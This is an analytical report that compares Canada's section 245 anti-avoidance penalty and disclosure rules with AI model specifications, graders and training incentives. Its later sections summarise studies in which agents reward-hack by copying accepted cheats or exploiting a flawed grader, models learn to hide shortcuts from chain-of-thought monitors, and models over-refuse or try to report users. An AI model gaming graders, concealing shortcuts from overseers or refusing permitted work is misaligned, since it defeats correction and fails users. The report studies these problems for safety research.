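The penalty also does not apply to taxpayers who reasonably relied on published government guidance or a court decision. They must show that their transaction was "identical or almost identical" to one that the guidance or decision dealt with. In a second letter, sent in September 2023, the Tax Executives Institute argued that this exception might be useless. If a court has already approved an identical transaction, section 245 is unlikely to apply to the next one, so no penalty would arise in the first place.

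The institute accepted that the exception could matter if the law changed in between. The exception could also help a group that copied Quebecor's plan. If the government now successfully argued that avoiding the stop-loss rules was abusive, the group would lose its tax benefit but might escape the penalty. The same could happen to a taxpayer who copied a plan after the Tax Court upheld it, if a higher court later reversed that decision.

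### How taxpayers disclose a transaction

Taxpayers must report some transactions whether or not they are worried about section 245. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Mandatory disclosure rules* explains that a taxpayer has 90 days to report a transaction if a tax benefit was one of its main purposes and it has one of three features. The features are an adviser's fee that depends on the tax result or the number of participants, a promise to keep the tax treatment confidential, and insurance or a similar guarantee against losing the tax benefit. Taxpayers must also report transactions that resemble those on a list the Minister publishes.

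A company with at least $50 million in assets that fails to make a required report owes $2,000 a week, up to the greater of $100,000 and 25 percent of the tax benefit. For a $1 million benefit, the penalty would reach its $250,000 maximum after 125 weeks. Under section 237.3, if the transaction has one of the three features, section 245 also applies without its abuse test while both the report and the penalty for not filing it are outstanding. The government can then deny the benefit without showing that the transaction defeated any provision's purpose.

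For other transactions, disclosure is optional. A taxpayer who files Form RC312 by the due date for that year's tax return avoids both the penalty and the longer reassessment period. A taxpayer who files up to a year late still avoids the penalty, but the CRA gets one extra year to reassess. Under section 237.3, filing is not an admission that section 245 applies.

The Tax Executives Institute (2025) told the CRA that the form still seemed to assume a tax benefit and an avoidance transaction, even when the taxpayer believed there was neither. The agency refused to change the form but said taxpayers could explain their view in the transaction details section.

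Optional filing is different from the CRA's Voluntary Disclosures Program, which is for people correcting past errors. Under the program's October 2025 terms, described in EY's *CRA announces streamlined Voluntary Disclosures Program* (2025), someone who comes forward before the CRA has contacted them about the error can have all the penalties and 75 percent of the interest cancelled, but must pay the estimated tax or ask for a payment plan. A company that files Form RC312 under the optional rule is not correcting an error. It keeps the tax saving unless the CRA successfully challenges it, and if it loses, it gets no reduction in interest.

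### Three more years to reassess

The CRA normally has three or four years from its first assessment of a return to reassess it. Subsection 152(4) now adds three years for an assessment under section 245, unless the taxpayer disclosed the transaction. The CRA can usually reassess after the normal period only if the taxpayer gave a waiver or made a careless or deliberate misstatement, or if one of the Act's special cases applies, but this extension requires no fault. With three more years, the Minister's late reassessment for the 1996 tax year in *Canada Trustco* would presumably have been in time.

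### When silence still pays

A simple model, devised for this report, shows whom these rules are likely to influence. It leaves out interest and fees for now. A scheme saves tax of B, the CRA has a chance *a* of auditing and challenging it, and a challenged taxpayer has a chance *q* of losing. Before 2024, the expected gain was B(1 − *aq*), which was never negative. Now a taxpayer who does not disclose the scheme expects B(1 − 1.25*aq*), because losing means repaying the saving plus a penalty of a quarter of it.

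The penalty alone therefore deters a scheme only if *aq* is above 0.8. Even a scheme certain to fail in court is worth trying if the chance of an audit is below 80 percent.

Disclosure removes the penalty but may attract an audit. If it raises the chance of an audit to *a′*, the expected gain is B(1 − *a′q*). Disclosing is better than staying silent only if *a′* is below 1.25*a*. The table compares two companies that each save $1 million and have a 50 percent chance of losing if challenged.

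| | Rarely audited company | Often audited company |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of audit without disclosure | 30% | 90% |
| Chance of audit with disclosure | 90% | 100% |
| Expected gain before 2024 | $850,000 | $550,000 |
| Expected gain now, undisclosed | $812,500 | $437,500 |
| Expected gain now, disclosed | $550,000 | $500,000 |

Disclosing is the better choice for the company that the CRA audits often, but not for the one it rarely audits. This is awkward for the government, which would learn the most from disclosures by companies it rarely audits. The Tax Executives Institute says the CRA generally audits its members every year, so they resemble the company that is audited often.

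Interest makes losing more expensive. Suppose the tax debt grows at 9 percent for eight years while the taxpayer earns 5 percent on the money. In today's money, losing costs about $1.35 for each dollar saved, even without a penalty. Interest alone would have deterred a scheme once *aq* passed about 0.74, which supports the institute's point that losing was never free. Adding the full penalty lowers that threshold to about 0.63. But interest also weakens the incentive to disclose, because taxpayers owe it whether or not they disclose. With interest included, disclosure is worthwhile only if *a′* is below about 1.19*a*.

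Legal fees discourage disclosure too. If fighting a challenge costs $200,000 whatever the result, disclosure adds $120,000 to the rarely audited company's expected fees but only $20,000 to the other company's.

The longer reassessment period may matter more than the penalty. Suppose the CRA has a 10 percent chance each year of finding an undisclosed scheme, or about 27 percent over three years and 47 percent over six. Suppose also that the taxpayer has a 50 percent chance of losing if the scheme is found, and ignore interest and fees. The extra three years alone then reduce the expected gain on $1 million by about $99,000, while the penalty alone reduces it by about $34,000. With both, the taxpayer does better by disclosing if the chance of an audit after disclosure is below about 59 percent, compared with 34 percent under the penalty alone. The extra years matter less if the CRA finds most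 schemes in the first few years or not at all.

### Penalizing people who could not know

The Tax Executives Institute's main objection was that taxpayers often cannot tell whether section 245 applies. It cited the split decision in *Lipson* and the government's roughly even record in court. In *Mady* (2017), Justice Hogan of the Tax Court said that both skilled advisers and the CRA struggle to find the boundaries of anti-avoidance rules.

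The penalty also treats some mistakes oddly, because a taxpayer who reads the Act's wording correctly but defeats its purpose can owe 25 percent, while one who misreads the wording generally owes no penalty unless grossly negligent. If the CRA argues that a taxpayer did both, the taxpayer may be better off losing on the wording. The institute feared that companies would settle on the wording even when they had a good defence. It also thought that judges might hesitate to find abuse if a penalty followed.

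Taxpayers can avoid the penalty without predicting what a judge will decide. They only have to recognize that the CRA might object and file a form disclosing the transaction. The penalty therefore applies mainly to failure to disclose, and a judge can find abuse in a disclosed transaction without worrying about punishing an honest mistake.

This reply is persuasive for a company that paid for a tax plan and received written advice about its risks. It is weaker for a company whose advisers had good reason to think section 245 would not apply. The institute also worried about tax benefits that a taxpayer never sought. Such cases should be rare, since the rule applies only if obtaining a tax benefit was one of the main purposes of a transaction. But the purpose test is objective, so a judge could find a tax purpose that the taxpayer sincerely denies.

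A defence for careful taxpayers would deal with most of these cases. The Act provides one against the penalty for failing to report a transaction with one of the three features, but not against the new penalty. Judges have read such a defence into other tax penalties that did not mention one. The institute feared they would not do so here, because Parliament had written a narrow exception instead. It also seriously doubted whether a penalty without a fault requirement was constitutional.

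The institute's alternative was to reverse the exception. The penalty would apply only if the government showed that the transaction was identical or almost identical to one that a court decision or published guidance had given the taxpayer reason to think section 245 would catch. This would give taxpayers fair warning, but the first people to use a new scheme could never owe the penalty. The institute suggested that the CRA could publish a longer list of abusive transactions. Officials would then have to add to the list each time advisers invented a new scheme, much as Parliament added specific rules before 1988. A defence for reasonable care would protect honest taxpayers while still allowing the penalty to apply to the first users of a new scheme.

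### Defensive filing and the first figures

The institute also predicted that cautious companies would report everything they did and overwhelm the CRA with harmless transactions. In November 2025, the CRA told the institute that taxpayers had made close to 200 optional filings and that it expected more. That is far from every transaction with a possible tax benefit, but it is a lot compared with the average of about 50 cases a year in which officials had considered applying section 245 up to March 2021.

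The total does not show whether the filings are useful. The government would learn much more from 200 filings about aggressive schemes than from 200 about routine reorganizations by companies it already audits. The CRA says it reviews every filing, decides case by case whether to investigate further, and generally shares the information with its regional audit teams. It did not say how often these reviews lead to an audit, which a taxpayer would need to know when deciding whether to file.

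The CRA does not appear to have published a count of penalties either, and penalties for the first transactions covered could still be years away. If a large public company did not disclose a transaction from late 2024, and the CRA first assessed that year's return in 2025, the agency could impose the penalty as late as 2032.

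## How interpreters could weaken a purpose clause in an AI specification

Parliament has not changed the wording of the abuse test in section 245 since 2005, but judges have found more or fewer schemes abusive depending on how they described the purpose of a provision. A purpose clause in an AI specification, meaning an instruction to follow the intent behind the words, could likewise achieve more or less depending on who interprets it and how.

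Suppose a shop owner tells an AI agent, a model that can take actions by itself, to reduce the number of open complaints to zero by Friday. The agent could answer the complaints, or it could mark them all as closed without reading them. Closing them unread would satisfy the wording of the instruction, just as the neighbours' bicycle sales satisfy the wording of the tax deduction. A purpose clause is meant to make the agent answer the complaints.

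### The model and its graders

The agent is the first interpreter, because it decides what the owner meant before anyone else sees the result. But its habits come from training, where other interpreters judged its earlier answers. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, describe how this works in Constitutional AI, a method from the developer Anthropic that trains a model on written principles:

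1. The model answers a request, and a copy of it criticizes the answer in light of one principle drawn at random.
2. The model revises its answer, and the developer trains a new model on the revisions.
3. The new model writes pairs of answers, and a grader decides which of the two fits a random principle better. The grader can be a separate model or the same one.
4. The developer trains the model towards the answers that the grader preferred.

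The principles therefore shape the model only as the critic and the grader interpret them. The grader can also be a person. For programming tasks, it may be an automated test that compares the output with an expected value, which involves no interpretation.

| Role | Canadian tax law | AI specification |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the rules | Parliament | The developer |
| Acts under them | The taxpayer | The model |
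| Decides what they mean | Independent judges | The model, and graders the developer chooses |
| Responds to a bad reading | Parliament amends the Act, and judges interpret the amendment | The developer edits the text, changes the graders or retrains the model |

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

OpenAI reorganized its specification, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand human intentions to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company now groups its guidance under five values and calls faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach".

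Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage closest to a purpose clause. OpenAI writes that a model that follows instructions only literally "fails to use its capabilities where they are most needed", in cases that people did not fully anticipate. But a model that privately decides what someone really wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". OpenAI applies the same approach to developers' instructions and its own, including those in the Model Spec. The clause therefore covers the document that contains it, much as section 245 covers the rest of the Income Tax Act. OpenAI also added a specific anti-avoidance rule, under which a model should not get around a restriction through delegation or indirect action.

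Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models relies less on rules. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action, and thinks the October changes may have widened the difference. A model trained mainly on character probably has more room to interpret an instruction's purpose. Its graders have less fixed text to compare its answers with, so they rely more on their own judgment.

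### When the intent is unclear

Under *Canada Trustco*, a taxpayer who has followed the Act's wording keeps the tax benefit if abuse is unclear. OpenAI doesn't favour the literal wording in this way. According to Mowshowitz, a model given an ambiguous request should try to satisfy each plausible meaning, ask for clarification if needed, or offer a safer alternative. In an earlier version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told models to "default to inaction" when two of its highest-level principles conflicted. Under that rule, the agent in the shop would leave the complaints open, whereas the Canadian default would let it close them unread.

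When the agent is in doubt, messaging the owner to ask is often the best choice. Canadian judges cannot ask the Parliament of 1963 what it meant by "control". Asking helps less when the agent is working overnight, or when the doubt concerns the specification itself rather than the owner's request. It also doesn't help a grader who is judging a finished answer.

Graders often have reason to doubt whether an answer complies with a rule. He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from the constitution Anthropic published in 2023, and had five openly available models judge whether the answers in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, including one requiring answers to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the figure was above 85 percent. Some of this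 disagreement may come from applying lofty rules to ordinary conversations, since it is hard to say whether a soup recipe, for example, indicates such a desire.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used a more detailed document, the Model Spec as it stood in 2025. They generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two worthwhile values, and collected answers from 12 leading models of the time. Three models then graded 5,000 answers from OpenAI's models against the full text. Each pair of graders agreed 68 to 77 percent of the time. The three scored 0.42 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means the agreement expected by chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose difficult requests, so graders would presumably agree more often about everyday ones.

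In one of the disputes, a grader used the purpose clause, which is about following the user's intent, to excuse a model that hadn't followed it. A user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in slang and emojis for friends, and the model refused. The grader approved the refusal because the clause, in a section headed "Respect the letter and spirit of instructions", let a model push back when a request ran against the user's best interests. Another grader thought the model should have helped, because users may ask a model to transform their own material.

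How much doubt a developer tolerates can matter more than the specification's text. Zhang and colleagues looked at the requests on which OpenAI's models had disagreed most. All five models failed on 9.7 percent of these requests when it took objections from two of the three graders to fail an answer, and on 49.4 percent when one objection was enough. A developer who copied the Canadian rule might fail an answer only if all three graders objected, and the figure would then be no higher than 9.7 percent.

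Models do not seem to share the Canadian judges' old preference for the text. He and colleagues told five judge models to read each rule narrowly, then broadly, and picked out the cases where the two readings gave opposite verdicts. In those cases, when given no instruction on how to read the rules, all five models tended to side with the broad reading, though on a few rules most of them leaned the other way. The models were fairly small and the rules were mostly general principles with little literal content, so larger models or more precise rules might give different results. Still, the evidence suggests that developers should worry about graders reading too much into a rule as well as too little.

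### Who should get the benefit of the doubt

The Supreme Court favoured taxpayers partly because people need to know how much tax they will owe before they act. That reason doesn't apply to a model. The agent in the shop has no money at stake and hasn't made plans based on the wording of the owner's instruction, so if a grader can't tell whether a shortcut was within the owner's intent, withholding the reward doesn't disrupt anyone's plans.

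A model that loses reward whenever a grader has doubts may learn to refuse too much or to ask about everything. The developer has to choose the standard of proof based on how it affects the model's behaviour, and can change it if the model starts to do either.

A user's position is closer to the taxpayer's. If the owner tells the agent to close every complaint from before 2020 without a reply, she should be able to rely on it to do so, even if it suspects she will regret it. OpenAI similarly says its models can point out consequences the user has overlooked, but should not treat a prediction of what the user might eventually decide as a decision already made.

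Users also need some protection from broad readings of the developer's rules. An early principle in Constitutional AI favoured answers that were less risky for humanity in the long run. He and colleagues point out that a model could take this as a reason to treat its users paternalistically. They cite Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report users to the authorities for conduct it judged egregiously immoral, though the company had not explicitly told it to. They accept that such behaviour is difficult to trace to any one principle.

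Resolving every doubt the same way would therefore be a mistake. When it is unclear whether a model may take a shortcut, the doubt can count against the model, but doubt about whether a vague rule restricts a user can count in the user's favour unless the possible harm is severe.

### Purpose stated or left to inference

The 2024 preamble explains section 245, but judges still have to infer why each of the Act's other provisions exists. The Model Spec's preamble has a similar limit. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published before the October changes, the preamble should help resolve ambiguity in applying the Spec, but an agent can't learn from it why a shop owner wants no open complaints.

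A model needs context to work out what people want. In October OpenAI added a subsection on how earlier conversations, memories and other evidence should inform that understanding. This material can help show intent, as ministers' statements did in *Deans Knight*. It can be better evidence, because it comes directly from the person whose intent matters, but a remark from last month may have been about a different task. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI as warning models not to generalize too far from context or let it override the details of a request.

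Developers can also reduce doubt by drafting more carefully. He and colleagues had one judge model apply each rule under 12 different methods of interpretation, mostly borrowed from law. They measured disagreement as entropy:

D = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Here p(y) is the share of the 12 readings with verdict y. On a yes-or-no question, D is 0 if all 12 readings agree, about 0.41 if one differs and 1 if they split evenly. Another model then rewrote five rules that had caused a lot of disagreement. One had required answers to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The model changed it to forbid answers that "promote or condone" them, and average disagreement over 5,000 new conversations fell from 0.265 to 0.027.

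Most of the seven people who checked the new wording saw no substantial change in meaning. But a model that says nothing when a user praises torture satisfies the new rule and not the old one. The rewrite made the rule easier to apply partly by requiring less of the model. Similarly, Parliament's test of legal control was clear but did not cover the deal in *Deans Knight*. He et al. warn that consistent judgments may not match what the rule's author intended.

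A developer can instead leave the rule unchanged and tell graders how to read it. He et al. tried this with five rules that had divided their five judge models. The models' disagreement was at or near its highest when they had no method to follow, although the methods that helped varied from rule to rule. A specification could therefore include directions for its graders, with worked examples of how to apply them. The examples should be difficult. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new Model Spec is that many of its examples have obvious answers, so neither a model nor a reader learns what OpenAI wants when its principles really conflict.

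### When the model infers the wrong purpose

Seven Supreme Court judges heard full argument in *Lipson* and still disagreed about the purpose of the attribution rule. An AI agent may have only one line of text and a few seconds to work out the purpose of an instruction. If it guesses wrong, a purpose clause can produce a worse result than literal obedience, because the user can at least foresee the result of a literal reading.

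Agreement among models doesn't rule out a mistake. In Zhang and colleagues' study, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The researchers thought this broke the Model Spec, which told models to present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion. It also included a similar example in which the model was supposed to help a tobacco company. The refusals are defensible, because the same document also called for factual accuracy. But if the researchers were right, all five models made the same error, and comparing their responses would not have revealed it.

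A model may also settle on a convenient purpose. The agent in the shop could reason that the owner only wants a tidy report for her accountant, so closing the complaints unread gives her what she needs. A taxpayer can make that kind of argument too, but a judge with no stake in the result eventually assesses it, while in a conversation with a model there may be nobody to assess the model's reasoning.

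Section 245 lets the government use a provision's purpose to deny a benefit that the wording allows, but taxpayers can't use the section to claim a benefit that the wording excludes. Copying this limit would help developers. The model would use an inferred purpose to rule out actions that its instructions seem to permit, but never to escape an explicit prohibition. It would sometimes obey a prohibition that the author would have waived, but it could ask for permission.

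### Accepted cheats as permission

The Tax Court judge in *DAC* inferred that Parliament had accepted a gap it left open, and the appeal court rejected the inference. A model can similarly learn in training that gaps are acceptable to use, without reasoning about what the developer wanted, because a shortcut that passes the grader gets as much reward as honest work. Getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking.

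Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether agents treat another agent's accepted cheat as permission. In 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests had a wrong expected answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade agents to write code aimed at particular tests, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task properly. In most of the experiments, agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' submitted code. The figures below come from several experiments with one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

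| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| A record containing only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always marked as rejected | 34% |

A general statement about the grader had a similar effect. When single agents read that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, although nobody had shown them a cheat. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when they had an empty record and no such statement. This resembles *Quebecor*, where the taxpayer relied on official bulletins, except that the agents also had an explicit rule against what they did.

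Vaid considers two explanations, that an accepted cheat may act as permission or that it may simply supply a method that works. Agents copied identical code more often when the record marked it as accepted, which fits the permission explanation. But many agents also copied cheats marked as rejected, so the method must matter too. Vaid also measured how closely the internal activity of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, resembled its activity when told that cheating was allowed. The score was 0.49 after an accepted cheat and 0.35 after the same cheat without a label, but the margins of error overlap, so this adds little evidence.

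A developer who finds an exploit late may also have trouble getting a model to treat it as something that was never allowed. After an honest teammate warned the others about the faulty test, 20 percent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 percent copied one that the system had already accepted.

Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this effect. It reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. Within one conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. The gap narrowed to 39 versus 32 percent when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

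Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but agents can also find one themselves. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, describes a Google DeepMind case study in which 100 agents worked on mathematical proofs under instructions not to cheat. The system automatically added every proof that passed the grader to a shared library. One agent found a flaw in the grader, and its exploit spread through the library in 27 minutes. Fourteen percent of the agents cheated, and about a quarter objected by auditing proofs, refusing to take part or filing complaints.

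Models also differ in how much their compliance changes after a peer escapes punishment. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, measured how often agents obeyed a rule after learning what had happened to a peer. With no fine in force, Grok 4.1 Fast complied in 60 percent of runs normally but in 8 percent after a peer had escaped punishment. At least seven other models also complied less often, while GPT-OSS-120B did not. Each figure comes from about 25 runs, so some of the smaller drops could be due to chance.

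None of these experiments tested a purpose clause. The agents in Vaid's experiments and at DeepMind had explicit prohibitions, which should be easier to follow than a general instruction to respect someone's intent. If acceptance can outweigh a clear rule, it could presumably outweigh a vaguer one. The models had also finished training, so the agents were responding to what they had just read. An exploit that earns reward during training changes the model, so its effect might last longer. Vaid treats the lasting effect of accepted cheats in training data as an open problem.

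### Developers without an independent court

Parliament could not replace the judges who decided *Canada Trustco*, and it did not give their successors new instructions on economic substance until 2024. A developer that dislikes how its graders read a purpose clause can replace them and retrain the model, so a bad reading should do less lasting damage than a bad precedent. But editing the text is not enough. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the October version of its rulebook.

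Developers can also find unclear passages before they cause harm. Canada waited 17 years for the Supreme Court's first judgments on section 245 because judges can only decide the cases that people bring, but a developer can generate thousands of test cases at any time. Zhang and colleagues found that all five OpenAI models failed together more than 13 times as often on the requests where their answers differed most as on the requests where they were most alike. Looking for disagreement among models is therefore an easy way to find passages that need rewriting.

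A drawback of the developer's control is that the same party writes the rules, chooses the interpreters and decides whether to correct them. He et al. note that AI training has nothing like an appeal court to review how graders interpret a rule. A grader from the same family as the model it grades may misread a rule in the same way the model does. A developer may also be slow to correct a reading that makes its models look better on tests. In Canada, the government has to argue section 245 before judges it does not control, who publish reasons that others can criticize.

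Outside researchers can do part of a court's work, but only if they can see the rules. Zhang and colleagues tested OpenAI's models against the Model Spec because in 2025 it was the only detailed specification a developer had published.

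## Penalties and disclosure in AI training

Canada's 2024 amendments pair a penalty with an exemption for taxpayers who disclose a transaction in time. A developer could try the same in training by penalizing a model for taking a shortcut unless the model reports it. For example, a shop owner's agent might close every complaint unread but avoid the penalty by admitting this in its summary.

### How a penalty changes a model

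In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times and a grader scores each attempt. In a common version, training makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. A penalty is a lower score. Suppose a grader gives the shop's agent 1 point for clearing all the complaints and half a point for clearing half. The grader gives 0 points if it detects that the agent closed complaints without reading them, but it detects this only when the agent's summary says so.

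| Attempt | Score | Compared with the average | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers every complaint | 1 | +0.375 | More likely |
| Answers half and reports the rest as open | 0.5 | −0.125 | Less likely |
| Closes them unread and says so | 0 | −0.625 | Less likely |
| Closes them unread and says nothing | 1 | +0.375 | More likely |

The penalty discourages shortcuts that the agent discloses, but training reinforces undisclosed shortcuts exactly as much as honest work. If the agent rarely manages to answer every complaint, most of its high-scoring attempts will be undisclosed shortcuts, and these will gradually become its usual behavior, even if it never plans to deceive anyone.

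A penalty works much better if the grader can detect the shortcut itself. In the experiment in *hacktrace* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-8B, wrote code that had to pass visible tests. After ordinary training, 82 to 91 percent of its passing answers were cheats. When the reward also subtracted a monitor's score for cheating, that share fell to 1.5 percent in the best setting, and honest passes rose from 5–8 percent of attempts to about 31 percent. A separate, larger model judged which answers were cheats, so the result doesn't depend on the monitor's verdicts, but it would miss a cheat that fooled both models.

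### Penalties that reach the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers search this text, called a chain of thought, for signs of cheating. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that penalizing models for these signs reduced cheating somewhat, but that the monitor reading the chain of thought then missed almost all the cheating that remained.

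Google made this mistake in a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached the written reasoning. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) analyses the run, and Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, features of the answers associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more common, while words about hacking became 61 percent less common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

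If the 26 percent rise is a fair measure of all shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. Those the model did not mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. The 61 percent drop therefore mostly means that the model wrote less about shortcuts it was still taking. Anyone who judged the run by the amount of hacking talk would have thought the penalty worked. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

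If a tax authority fined companies for filing a disclosure form, it would likewise receive fewer forms, but it could not tell from the drop whether avoidance had fallen.

Weaker pressure may do less harm. OpenAI found that some of its graders had seen the reasoning of models it later released, including in 1.5 percent of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Its measure of how easily a monitor can read the models' reasoning stayed fairly constant. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization that OpenAI had consulted, mostly accepts OpenAI's conclusion. But the reviewer points out that the measure could miss a rare but important change. If a model had mentioned a wish for power in one affected attempt out of a thousand, training might have taught it to stop mentioning it, and the overall score would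 have looked the same. Anthropic had made a similar error in 8 percent of training episodes for three of its models.

Developers may be able to repair some of the damage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's answer, whatever the reasoning contains. The training doesn't use a monitor, so the model gets no practice in evading one. This method made the reasoning easier to monitor in three models whose reasoning had become less revealing, one of them through training against a monitor. Concealment also isn't inevitable, as Bakker and Anwar report that they tried and failed to produce one kind of it in two other models.

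In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, however, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) expect OpenAI's models to become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they become more intelligent, partly because they can do more without writing anything down.

### When honesty earns more than silence

Under the Canadian rules, disclosure is worthwhile only if it costs the taxpayer less than staying silent. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) tested a similar condition on small models. In one task, a model examined short Python programs, half of which contained a planted bug. If it answered "buggy", it had to give an input on which the program failed, and it earned a reward *r* only if the input worked. If it answered "correct", it earned a smaller reward *b* without evidence, even when the program was faulty. The model faced the same choice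 between a safe bluff and a risky honest answer, although it was not confessing to anything it had done.

If a share *p* of the model's bug reports succeed, honesty should survive when

*pr* / *b* > 1

A model that succeeds 70 percent of the time would therefore need to earn at least 1.43 times as much for a proven bug as for a bluff. Across seven combinations of task and model, no run above this threshold ended with honesty at 20 percent or less. Six of the combinations also had a ratio below 1 at which every run collapsed.

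The threshold predicts the end of a run better than the start. The model also trains on correct programs, and rewards for calling them correct make it more likely to call buggy ones correct too. Bottman and Oblomkov call the strength of this effect κ, and show that a training step increases honesty only if the ratio exceeds 1 + κ, with *p* weighted towards the programs on which the model still gives both answers. The effect fades as the model settles on an answer for the correct programs. In the programming runs at a ratio of 1.25, honesty fell nearly to zero and was still recovering when training ended, so a developer who looked early would have decided that the incentive had failed.

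Rewarding honesty too heavily caused a different problem, because the two programming models learned to report bugs that didn't exist. At a ratio of 3, they classified only 45 and 52 percent of correct programs as correct, down from 80 and 74 percent before training. The Tax Executives Institute had feared a similar effect, that companies would file forms about harmless transactions.

The condition also shows why the Canadian terms would be hard to copy. Suppose a shortcut earns the shop's agent 1 point, and the grader catches 30 percent of the shortcuts that the agent doesn't report. When caught, the agent loses the point and a further 0.25 as a penalty. Honest work earns 1 point when it succeeds, which is 60 percent of the time.

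| Terms | Silent shortcut earns | Honest work earns | What a reported shortcut must earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% caught, fine of 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.6 | No amount works |
| 30% caught, fine of 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Between 0.4 and 0.6 |
| 80% caught, fine of 1 | −0.6 | 0.6 | Between −0.6 and 0.6, so zero is enough |

A reported shortcut has to receive more reward than an unreported one, or the agent learns to hide its shortcuts. It also has to receive less than honest work, or the agent learns to cheat openly. Under the first set of terms, which use Canada's 25 percent penalty rate, these two requirements conflict. With a penalty of 1, a range of rewards meets both, but the developer still has to reward the agent for cheating. To give no reward for a reported shortcut and still make reporting the better choice, the developer needs either much better detection or a penalty above about 2.3. On a harder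 task, where honest work succeeds less often, the range of rewards that meets both requirements is narrower.

### Scoring the confession separately

Developers can avoid this conflict by scoring the report separately. In 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write a confession after the main answer, and rewarded its honesty separately from success at the task. The confession does not affect the task score, so an agent that admits closing the complaints unread keeps the reward it received for closing them. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the confessions rarely missed misbehaviour.

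Confession training protects disclosure more fully than the Canadian exemption does, because a model can't lose reward by admitting to a shortcut, while a company that files the disclosure form can still lose its tax saving. But the shortcut still earns as much reward as before, so the developer has to discourage it in some other way, such as by using what the confessions reveal to repair the task's grader.

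Another concern, raised in *Split Personality Training*, is that the same network produces the answer and the confession, so training one could in theory make the other worse. The paper's method puts honest reporting in a small add-on that is switched off while the model answers. The paper also describes work by Li and colleagues, who trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions and found that the models then also admitted to hidden goals in adversarial tests. Disclosure can therefore spread beyond the cases in which a developer rewarded it.

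Without a reward for admitting failure, whether a model does so depends largely on luck. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained 20 copies of a small model that already tended to admit its failures. The training used arithmetic puzzles and rewarded only correct solutions. The trained models solved between 34 and 49 percent of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26 to 90 percent. The average was 63 percent, only slightly below the starting model's 68 percent, so the training did not consistently teach the models to hide their failures. Even a change in how the computer rounded its calculations could determine whether a model admitted most of its failures or hid them.

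The researchers reduced this variation by penalizing the model for drifting from how it originally responded after a failure. The penalty also reduced the number of puzzles the smallest models solved. A developer who measures only task success could therefore release a model that conceals most of its failures, even though another run of the same training would have produced a candid one.

### When the auditor also learns

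In a 1968 paper, the economist Gary Becker treated crime as a calculation that compares the gain with the chance of being caught and the punishment. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply this idea to two models that train together, a solver that answers and an auditor that decides whether to check. In their simplest version, the two reach a balance when

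audit rate = Ω / (*r*ₐ − *r*ₘ)

good-behaviour rate = (*c* − *k*) / (*c* + *f*)

Here Ω is what the solver gains from misbehaving, and *r*ₐ − *r*ₘ is its reward for a good answer minus its reward for a bad one that the auditor catches. The auditor gains *c* for a catch and loses *k* for each check and *f* for a false alarm.

The solver's penalty affects only the first equation. If a developer doubles the gap by making the penalty harsher, the auditor eventually checks half as often and the solver misbehaves as much as before. To improve the solver's behaviour in this model, the developer has to change the auditor's reward. Agarwal and colleagues note that the balance is generally unstable, so their method keeps adjusting both rewards during training.

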